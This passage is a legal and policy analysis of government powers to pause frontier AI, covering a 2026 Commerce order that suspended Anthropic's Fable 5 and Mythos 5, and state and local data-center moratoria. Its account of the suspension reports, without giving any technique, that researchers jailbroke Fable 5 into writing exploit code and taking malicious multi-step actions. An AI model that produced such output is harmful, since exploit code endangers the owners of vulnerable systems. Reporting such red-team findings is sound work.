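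President Joe Biden also used the Defense Production Act in a 2023 order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order in 2025. The act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives them a defense against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to let companies coordinate medical supplies. AI companies that wanted to pause together might use such an agreement to address the antitrust problem that one signatory of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter raised, if the president agreed that the pause would serve national defense.

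The latest threat to use the act against a frontier developer had the opposite aim. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February 2026. Anthropic was refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and Hegseth warned that he might invoke the act to make the company provide its services without those restrictions.

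The table compares these powers with a new act of Congress.

| | Construction | Training | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export controls** | Almost no reach | Could exclude foreign researchers | Could stop access by foreign nationals |
| **IEEPA** | Could ban chip imports | Weak without a foreign interest | Doubtful, because of the Berman Amendment |
| **Defense Production Act** | Could divert scarce materials | Could divert compute | No clear power |
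| **New act of Congress** | Yes | Yes | Yes, but most open to free speech claims |

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organizations, which were to use it to defend computer systems.

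Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with compute, then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that he declined.

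At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a license. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties for violations, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Both models were offline by midnight, according to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

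Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no details about how. Sacks was more specific, claiming that the jailbreak made it possible to operate a cyber weapon.

Anthropic obeyed but objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the jailbreak as narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments". It also repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical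 facts. Amodei had called for such a power in an essay days earlier.

Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, shutting off Fable 5 did little to keep this particular ability from foreign spies. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered only Amazon's findings. A researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute had announced that in a few hours his team had built a jailbreak that got malicious answers from Fable 5. In two more days, the team extended it so that the model would sometimes take several malicious actions in a row.

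### How the order ended

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked what standard Commerce had applied, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Two of the four, Obernolte and Lieu, helped introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act the following month.

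Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on 23 June. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), the company called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA.

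On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a list of American organizations. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to set aside staff and compute for government testing. Commerce gained these commitments even though no existing law required them.

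Legion dropped its suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms. No court decided whether the order was lawful.

### Whether Commerce had the power

Rozenshtein found the legal basis "facially plausible" but the facts unclear. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's argument that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and that they exist to govern civilian products with military uses, such as frontier models.

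The weak point is whether using a model over the internet counts as receiving an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, but doesn't see the model's weights, design or code. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations, and that Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it.

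A chatbot's answers probably shouldn't count as a controlled release under the deemed-export rule just because rivals can use them to copy the model by distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The government could argue that they should count, but the rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes work backward from it to the source code.

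Another theory treats the models' answers as the export. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. But the theory doesn't fit an order that covered every answer, including harmless ones, and Lutnick's letter was about the models rather than particular outputs.

The order was also much broader than the rule Lutnick cited, which concerns military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He applied it to the citizens of every country, including allies. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law may not cover such use.

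The critics have the better argument about ordinary users. They have a weaker one about foreign employees who handle the weights directly.

A lawsuit would still have been hard to win quickly. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law the drilling companies used against the first offshore moratorium, so Legion had to argue that Commerce had no power to issue the order at all.

### How far the method would stretch

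Anthropic withdrew a leading model from its customers within hours of receiving a letter from one official. This worked because Anthropic chose to obey at once, ran the model on servers it could control, and couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones.

Another developer that had already published its model's weights could not have recalled them, and one that checked its customers' passports could have kept serving Americans. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to identify which of their users are foreign nationals, in case more models come under export controls. The better businesses get at this, the less a similar order would affect customers inside the United States.

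R Street argues that export controls can work only where there are physical chokepoints. This is a strong objection to controls on weights that somebody has copied to a portable drive, but a weaker one to controls on a model that customers can reach only through its developer's servers, because those servers are a chokepoint.

The order did not stop training or construction. Anthropic's American employees could still use both models and train their successors, and every other developer could continue as before. The order is therefore evidence only about a release pause at one cooperative company.

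The order may have made other developers more cautious. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that OpenAI had to let the government preview its GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July. The order also upset allies. The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, and French politicians urged Europeans to support their own AI companies. If more countries build frontier models because they can't rely on American ones, federal orders will reach a smaller share of the world's models.

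### Limits on a president acting alone

The leading case on presidential power over private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he couldn't, because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him the power.

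Judges often use Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in that case to sort presidential orders. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the action, less certain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against its wishes. Congress has been silent on a general AI pause. If it voted down the Moratorium Act and a later president imposed the same halt by order, that president would be closer to Truman's position, because Congress had considered and rejected, in 1947, a power to seize plants during strikes.

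A president who relies on a statute must show that it covers the order. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a decision of vast economic or political importance. In 2021 the Supreme Court used this reasoning against a national eviction moratorium that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed under a 1944 public health law. Congress had itself passed an earlier, narrower moratorium, and the Court wanted Congress to authorize any further one.

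The tariff case, *Learning Resources*, tested the same idea against IEEPA. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled against him 6 to 3. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that Trump's case depended on two words in the act, "regulate" and "importation", separated by 16 others, and that those words "cannot bear such weight" (quoted in SCOTUSblog, *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs*, 2026).

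Only three justices signed the part of the opinion that applied the major questions doctrine to an emergency law. Three others reached the same result by reading the law's text in the ordinary way. A future president could therefore still argue that the doctrine is weaker in an emergency.

The ruling is less of a threat to a ban on chip imports than to the tariffs, because IEEPA lists the power to "prevent or prohibit" imports but doesn't mention tariffs. The ruling is more of a threat to a general training pause. The Court described the act's powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or control Americans engaged in foreign commerce, and a developer training a model in Iowa may be neither.

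An unlawful order can last a long time. Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that lower courts ruled against the tariffs but put their decisions on hold, so the tariffs stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled, about a year after Trump announced the first of them. A training pause that courts eventually struck down could achieve most of its purpose in that time.

### Notice and motive

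Judges can also block federal orders quickly. After Anthropic refused Hegseth's terms, he labeled it a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing business with it. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin blocked these measures within about a month, and on 27 August she ruled against the government on most of Anthropic's claims.

Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public. They had also given the company no notice and no chance to respond. The government may skip those steps in a genuine emergency, but Lin didn't accept worries about hypothetical future models as an emergency, because the military would decide whether to deploy those models.

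An order that paused training would also rest on fears about future models. The government would have a better case for urgency than Hegseth had, since it doesn't control when a developer finishes its next model or starts using it. The order would be hard to defend if it singled out a company that had annoyed the president. An order to the whole industry would avoid much of the suspicion of retaliation.

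Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's argument from *Youngstown*, holding that the company hadn't shown that Trump clearly exceeded his authority when he told federal agencies to stop using its products. Truman, by contrast, had taken over private companies' mills, and a pause would also control what companies did with their own property.

Notice would be less of a problem for Congress, because the right to a hearing applies mainly to decisions about particular people or companies. A law that halted all large training runs wouldn't require a hearing for each developer.

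### Whether a pause would restrict speech

Developers might argue that the First Amendment protects models as speech. They would have some support from *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption programs, in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the code did rather than any idea it expressed.

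Model weights look less like speech than source code does, because training software produces them and nobody can read them as an argument. A model's answers look more like speech, but in May 2025, at an early stage of a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

A construction pause is the safest from this kind of claim, because a limit on power capacity or liquid cooling applies regardless of what the models running there produce. A cap on training compute would be a little more exposed, but it also applies regardless of a model's output. A release pause is the simplest to administer but probably the easiest to challenge as censorship, because courts are especially suspicious of orders that forbid publication in advance. An official who blocked a model because of the information it gave about computer security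 would also be judging its content.

TikTok's history shows how much congressional action matters. Trump tried to ban the app in 2020 under IEEPA, but federal judges blocked him, partly because IEEPA exempts informational materials. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose the American market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that national security justified the law.

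Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce the law and extended the delay several times. He could do the same with a pause that Congress passed over his veto.

### Compensation for halted property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts property severely enough. Owners normally have to sue for money afterward and can't use this rule to block the law, so compensation affects the cost of a pause more than its legality. If a president had no power to order the pause, a company would instead ask a court to cancel the order.

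The main precedent on moratoria is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002). The agency had stopped almost all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months, from 1981 to 1984, while it wrote a plan to protect the lake. Landowners argued that losing all use of their land for that long was automatically a taking. The Supreme Court disagreed 6 to 3, because land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. Courts must instead weigh the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

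Under the ruling, a government could still owe compensation for a 32-month ban. The landowners had relied only on the automatic rule, so the Court never applied the weighing test to their case. It also suggested that judges should be especially skeptical of a moratorium that lasts more than a year.

A company with an empty site would have a weak claim against a construction pause because it could still build a warehouse there. The owner of a half-finished data center would have a stronger claim, especially under the open-ended Moratorium Act. It could argue that it had invested in good faith with permits in hand, and that nobody could tell when its property would regain its value.

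Chips make the comparison with Lake Tahoe harder because they lose value as they age. Suppose a company has bought $600 million of chips for an unfinished data center, and the chips lose value evenly over five years. After a 32-month halt they would have lost 32/60 of their value, or $320 million, and lifting the ban would not restore it. The company could reduce its loss by selling the chips or installing them elsewhere, but the Moratorium Act's bans on upgrades and exports would make both harder and so strengthen the company's claim.

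Even a loss of that size might not be enough. The Supreme Court has upheld land-use rules that cut a property's value by about 75 percent, in *Euclid v. Ambler* (1926), and by more than 90 percent, in *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915).

The federal government came closest to halting a whole industry during the Second World War. In October 1942 the War Production Board closed most of the country's gold mines so that their workers and equipment could go to mines more useful to the war effort, and they stayed shut until 1945. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused the owners compensation because the government had ordered them to stop mining but had not taken over the mines. A peacetime court might be more willing to award compensation, but by the same reasoning, chip owners would have a weaker claim if a training pause left them in control of their chips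 than if the government took control.

Congress could reduce the cost by exempting data centers already under construction when the law passed, but those are the projects closest to adding new compute.

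## What states and localities can halt, and what their moratoria have done

A town council can stop a data center with less legal trouble than a president can, because the company needs local permission before it builds. In June, the Cato Institute counted 116 municipal moratoria. Since then, New York, Oregon and Texas have halted part of the approval process statewide, and dozens of communities voted for limits in November. All of these measures restrict construction but not the training or release of models.

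### Who controls what a data center needs

| What the data center needs | State or local control | Federal control |
|---|---|---|
| **Land** | Zoning and building permits | Federal land |
| **Water and air permits** | Water rights and most permits | National minimum standards |
| **Electricity** | Retail prices, terms of service and local lines | Wholesale prices and transmission between states |
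| **Tax breaks** | Sales and property tax exemptions | Federal taxes |

A state can stop a project by withholding land, permits or electricity, but ending a tax break only makes the project more expensive. Oregon paused tax breaks for data centers under one state program this year, according to KLCC's *Gov. Tina Kotek says she now supports a data center moratorium* (2026).

Counties have little zoning power over federal land, and in July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites for AI data centers. States have only partial control over electricity, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees wholesale power and interstate transmission. Most of Texas runs on a separate grid that FERC largely doesn't regulate, so Texas officials have unusually wide control over who connects to it.

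Congress changed part of this division with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on 3 December 2026, two days after it passed the House 249 to 176. Coin Insider's *U.S. Law Requires New Transmission Pricing for Crypto Miners* (2026) reports that the law bars utilities from charging other customers for the extra cost of serving a data center and gives FERC 90 days to revise how it prices transmission. Libnanews' *Trump signe la réforme énergétique* reports that states keep their authority over retail rates and can treat data centers as a separate class of customer. It is less clear how large a data center must be before FERC's rules apply. TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* (2026) put the threshold in the Senate's version at 20 megawatts, but Coin Insider found no consumption threshold in the transmission section of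 the law.

The act also shortens the time for environmental challenges, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to block construction. Some communities may therefore have fewer ways to stop a project, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. These changes mainly concern reviews under federal environmental laws, so a county should still be able to refuse to rezone a field.

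### How far a state can go

No federal law reserves AI safety to the federal government, so a state halt on construction has little to conflict with. If Congress did reserve it, companies might argue that a state's construction ban was really an attempt to regulate AI. *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) suggests they would probably lose.

Virginia had banned uranium mining, and a company wanted to mine a large deposit under private land. Federal law governs the safety of processing uranium and storing the waste, but leaves mining on private land to the states. The company argued that Virginia's legislators were really worried about radiation from processing and waste. The Supreme Court upheld the ban 6 to 3. In the lead opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch refused to examine the legislators' motives because the ban covered only mining.

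In this comparison, building a data center is like mining uranium, and training a model is like processing it. Under Gorsuch's reasoning, a state could stop construction even if its legislators were motivated by fear of the models. But only two justices joined his opinion. Three others upheld the ban on narrower grounds, and the 1983 ruling on California's nuclear plants had relied on the state's economic purpose. A cautious legislature would therefore still cite water and electricity as its reasons. A state pause on training would not have the same protection, because it would regulate the activity that Congress had reserved for federal regulation.

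The Constitution also limits how states can affect interstate trade, even where Congress has passed no law. Under this limit, known as the dormant commerce clause, a state generally can't favor its own businesses over those of other states, and a court may strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to uphold a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs bred in cramped conditions. Nearly all the pork eaten in California came from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to change their barns or lose the market. All nine justices rejected the producers' broadest argument, that a state law is almost automatically invalid if in practice it controls business outside the state.

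A construction halt is easier to defend than the pork law because it applies only to buildings inside the state. Exemptions for local institutions need more care. MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year* reports that the state's order exempts Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities. An out-of-state developer might call that favoritism, although courts give states more room to favor public projects than private local firms.

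The pork ruling could also help a state reach beyond its borders. California could ban the sale of any model trained above a set size during a pause, wherever the training took place. A developer with chips in Texas would have to choose between the training run and customers in California. Such a law would face the same free speech claims as a federal release pause. It would also have to survive a court's weighing of its burdens against its benefits, an issue that split the justices in the pork case.

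### What Congress cannot make a county do

A national construction pause would bind companies directly, but the anti-commandeering rule means that Congress could not make a county's building inspector enforce it, even though the inspector would probably see a breach first. Congress could reduce the problem in several ways:

- It could make companies send the Energy Department copies of their local permit applications, because the rule doesn't protect private firms.
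- It might be able to make counties hand over permit records. In *Printz*, the handgun case, the Court left open whether Congress can demand information alone from local officials.
- It could pay states to help, within limits. In 1987 the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that allowed drinking under 21. In 2012 it ruled that Congress could not threaten all of a state's Medicaid funding.
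- It could let willing states run the pause under federal minimum standards and send federal staff to the rest.

Federal inspectors would still have a lot of work in states that refused. Ohio has 257 data centers, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Only some would count as AI data centers under the Moratorium Act, and inspectors would have to determine which.

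A governor's party doesn't reliably predict whether a state would help with a pause. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats flipped six governorships in November, giving them 30 and their first majority since 2011. But a Democratic governor vetoed Maine's moratorium, and a Republican governor ordered the freeze in Texas.

The same rule keeps Congress from directly forbidding local moratoria, but Congress could give companies a federal right to build. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 does something similar for cell towers. It lets localities decide where towers go but bars them from prohibiting wireless service. A comparable law for data centers could end most local moratoria, and it would be legally much more secure than the ban on state AI laws that the House passed in 2025.

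### Trump's order against state AI laws

The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strike the House's ten-year ban on state AI laws from a larger bill, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025). Trump then tried to discourage such laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, including on the ground that they interfere with interstate commerce. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them.

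An executive order doesn't override state law by itself. The task force would need to persuade a judge that a state law violated the Constitution or an existing federal statute. After the pork ruling, the interstate commerce argument is hard to win against a law that treats local and outside firms alike.

The order barely addresses where data centers can be built. It called for a federal law to preempt state AI rules, but said the proposal should not preempt state laws on AI data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Developers brought the lawsuits against local moratoria discussed below, relying mainly on their property rights and the limits of local power.

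### New York's two moratoria

New York has one moratorium in force and a stricter one that the governor has not yet signed. On 4 June 2026 the legislature voted for a one-year halt to certain state permits for data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more (Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026)). The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

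Governor Kathy Hochul said in May that she was not considering "a flat-out moratorium". On 14 July she signed her own order instead of the bill. The order sets a higher threshold than the bill, at 50 megawatts, and doesn't affect local permits or state applications that were already complete. It also exempts sites used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or research, MeriTalk reports. As of 23 November, Hochul had not signed or vetoed the bill, and she has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026).

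Tech:NYC, a trade group that includes Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, called the order "pretty moderate" and prefers it to the bill (WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026)). An industry choosing between two halts would probably prefer the milder one, but the group's response also suggests that these developers don't see the order as a serious threat to their work.

Estimates of how much the order stopped differ widely. Hochul said the state had 30 applications pending. The Pew Research Center had counted only six planned data centers in February, alongside 148 existing ones, according to Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). In May, data centers and other very large users wanted to connect more than 12 gigawatts of demand to the state's grid. But New York had not yet attracted the largest data centers, according to AP's *New York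 won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026). The order may have prevented future growth more than it interrupted existing plans.

Reuters' *New York becomes the first state to impose a data center moratorium* (2026) reports that the halt will end early if the state finishes its new environmental standards. The state therefore controls both the halt and the condition for ending it, as Cambridge did in 1976.

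### Oregon and Texas

On 8 September, the office of Oregon's governor, Tina Kotek, said the state had no authority to impose a statewide moratorium on data centers. She instead halted any unapproved sale, lease or permit involving state land for a data center until 1 July 2027 (Jefferson Public Radio's *Gov. Kotek pauses data centers on state land* (2026)). In October she broadened the halt by telling environmental regulators to stop issuing air and water pollution permits for new or expanding data centers until July. Most large data centers can't be built without those permits, even on private land, according to KLCC's *Gov. Kotek expands Oregon data center moratorium* (2026).

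Kotek wants to use the time to study an advisory committee's recommendations while the legislature, which meets in January, considers new laws. Amazon has more than a dozen very large data centers in eastern Oregon and a direct interest in lifting the permit freeze. It said the freeze could deprive the state of thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment.

The state-land order also led Oregon's transportation department to pause 20 applications to lay fiber broadband cable, according to D'Attaray (2026), in *Oregon Governor’s New Order Pauses Fiber Broadband Projects*. This effect was probably unintended. Officials drafting a national halt would need to decide how far it extended to the cables and power lines that data centers share with other users.

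Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators in August to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state completed an audit. About 1,800 projects were waiting, many of them speculative, with a combined demand of 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) reports that only 28 of 377 companies answered a state survey about their plans.

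Depp opposes moratoria and argues that Texas's problem is how it screens proposed projects. Regulators could demand deposits that developers forfeit if they make no progress, proof that they control the site, and payment for new power lines. This is persuasive if the aim is to protect the grid from projects that will never be built, but it would not help limit the growth of compute, because the developers best able to pay the deposits are the ones building the largest data centers.

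### States that chose rules instead

Maine's legislature passed the first statewide moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data center in a town struggling after its mill closed. The project was planned for the former paper mill in Jay, which once employed more than 1,000 people, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Data center bans don’t protect communities. They paralyze them* (2026). Members of Congress from struggling districts could raise the same objection to a national moratorium. By late October, at least 15 states other than New York were considering a ban or a pause.

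South Dakota rejected a moratorium and passed what the state calls a Data Center Bill of Rights, under which large facilities must pay their own costs and local governments can regulate or block them. California also chose rules over a halt. On 21 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven laws on energy and water reporting, environmental review and electricity costs, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Comprehensive Regulatory Framework For Data Centers* (2026). Most take effect on 1 January 2027, but state regulators must still write important details.

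Pennsylvania's standards on power, labor and community benefits are voluntary, and companies that meet them get faster permits, tax incentives and help from the state. California's experience supports the rules-first approach for electricity and water, since the state wrote its seven laws without stopping construction. None of them restricts the training of AI models.

### Local moratoria in court

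Developers have challenged local moratoria in several states, with mixed results. The cases below all drew press or legal coverage, so they can't show how often moratoria survive a challenge.

Officials in Hill County, Texas, voted 3 to 2 in May for a one-year moratorium on data centers outside city limits. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, arguing that the county had no authority to impose the moratorium and had made the company's purchase rights worthless. The county repealed the moratorium and set up an approval process for data centers instead. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) takes the repeal as support for the claim that Texas counties lack broad power to halt projects. The repeal reasonably suggests that the county doubted its case, but no judge had ruled on whether counties have that power.

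Logan County, Illinois, also had trouble with its moratorium, though it did not lose a lawsuit. The county board approved a 12-month pause in May, but the local state's attorney then declared it invalid. Officials could therefore consider a $5 billion data center as early as August, according to *Data center moratorium declared invalid* (Olsen, 2026).

A judge exempted a developer from a one-year moratorium that Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted in February. The developer had spent $11 million on a proposed 750-megawatt cryptocurrency mining site before the county acted, according to Beck (2026), in *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From One-Year Ban*.

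Two Missouri courts ruled differently on moratoria challenged by companies linked to the same developer. In October a court blocked Benton County's moratorium while the lawsuit continued. In November another judge refused to block Springfield's because the company had not shown that it was suffering irreparable harm (KSMU's *Injunction denied in Springfield data center moratorium case* (2026)). Neither ruling settles whether the moratorium in that case is lawful.

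Developers may find it harder to win quickly in federal court. A Tennessee judge dismissed a challenge to a data center moratorium in October, partly because the developer had been inconsistent about what property right it claimed, though the developer can sue again (Monterose, 2026, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). A Michigan city has asked a judge to dismiss another case, arguing that a one-year pause isn't a final land-use decision (Goldberg, 2026, *Mich. City Says Data Center Moratorium Suit Is Premature*). If courts accept that argument, a short moratorium could expire before a court rules on it. Other developers claim in federal lawsuits that local moratoria single them out and deny them due process (Law360, *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process*).

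The main weakness in the Hill County and Logan County moratoria is that counties and towns have only the powers their state gives them. A national pause would not have this weakness, because Congress's authority comes from the Constitution. A state legislature could give counties the power they lack by passing an ordinary law, as South Dakota did. Congress could not grant counties powers that their state withholds, at least not without raising further constitutional questions.

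### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers and chose new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Engadget reported 45 measures. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia tally of at least 50 for the whole year, with voters favoring greater limits in 46 of the 47 decided so far. Crowell & Moring's figure of more than 40 restrictions fits the full year better than the single day.

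These results are more modest than the wave of bans campaigners have described. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that, apart from one town, voters either banned construction or halted all planned facilities. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) has a sweeping headline, but its text identifies at least six places that specifically voted to ban construction and stop planned projects. Many of the other measures apply only above a certain size, often 25 megawatts, or for a limited time, such as 180 days. Some trackers, including Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which several news reports relied on, also count nonbinding advisory questions.

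The strictest measures include outright bans in Ohio, where data centers were on 20 ballots. Urbana and Hubbard approved theirs with 76 and 77 percent of the vote. A 10-year ban in Kansas covers data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Only another public vote can reverse it, so it is harder to end than an ordinary council moratorium. But it allows data centers whose cooling systems keep water use within that limit, however many AI chips they hold.

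The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government could approve large industrial projects, including data centers of about 100 megawatts.

The campaign group Data Center Resistance claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. If that is roughly right, the extra money did little to change the results. But the group has an obvious stake in the comparison, and a national total could hide towns where the companies spent nothing.

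### What happened to the projects

Permits and court cases provide the best evidence of how moratoria affect individual projects. Chatham County's moratorium delayed a 750-megawatt project until a judge let it proceed. Logan County's moratorium stopped applying before it could block Hut 8's $5 billion project. Moratoria often don't affect approved projects at all, because state law in many cases protects developers that already have their permits. In New York's Rockland County, the town of Orangetown was considering a moratorium that would not affect DataBank's plan to expand its existing data center (Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium on Large Data Centers* (2026)).

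National totals are much less reliable. The Washington Examiner piece claims, without giving a source, that local opposition has blocked or delayed more than $160 billion in projects since 2024. Combining blocked and delayed projects is also misleading, because a data center that opens six months late still adds its full compute. The figure also covers all kinds of opposition, including lawsuits and refused rezonings, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from moratoria.

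Industry representatives say a halt simply sends projects elsewhere. Digital Realty, which operates data centers, told Reuters that New York's order would probably push investment out of the state. Depp treats relocation as certain, because customers still want computing after one place refuses to host it. The reasoning is plausible, but neither lists projects that moved.

Salem, Oregon, is a small but well-documented example of displacement. Governor Kotek canceled the sale of about 32 acres of state land for a data center, according to the Oregon Governor's Office's *Governor Kotek Directs State to Withdraw Land for Proposed Salem Data Center*. Just before the city council met to consider a moratorium, the developers submitted plans for privately owned land, so they could avoid the governor's decision without leaving the city. The AI Now Institute describes another case, a project near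 Memphis that crossed a state line. These two examples show that displacement happens, but not how often.

To measure whether moratoria push projects elsewhere, a researcher would need a list of the projects under way before each moratorium and the same companies' later applications in other places. The researcher would also need to compare them with similar projects in places without a moratorium, since companies often change their plans for other reasons. Speculative applications would distort the results. A developer may apply in three counties for one data center, intending to build wherever it gets power first. If one county imposes a moratorium and the developer builds in another, the project appears to have moved, although the developer might have built there anyway.

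The size of the queues suggests that one state's halt would have little effect on the national total. Moving every gigawatt waiting in New York to Texas would add about 2.5 percent to the 474 gigawatts already waiting there. Both queues contain projects that nobody will build, so the true percentage could be quite different. But a company turned away by New York would face plenty of competition for power in Texas, and may have to wait for a connection even without a freeze there.

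Local halts may also help companies that have already built data centers. National Law Review, in advice for developers and investors, cites early market commentary that operating data centers and fully approved sites are becoming more valuable because they face less new competition. The extra value goes to the owners of existing compute, including the large cloud companies that many campaigners want to restrain.

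Very few of the 2026 moratoria have run their full term, so it is too early to say how they usually end. Under pressure from a lawsuit, Hill County replaced its moratorium with an approval process. Springfield was likely to extend its moratorium through February. The pauses in New York and Oregon are due to end in July 2027 and will better show whether officials can finish new rules within a year under scrutiny from technology companies, unions and voters.

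### Why power limits say little about AI risk

Local moratoria set their limits by electricity, water or land, which are good measures of the burden on neighbors but poor measures of how dangerous a model is. The table shows how many advanced AI chips would fit under limits and in projects of the sizes described above, assuming each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling.

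| Power | Where the figure comes from | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | New York legislature's bill | 10,000 |
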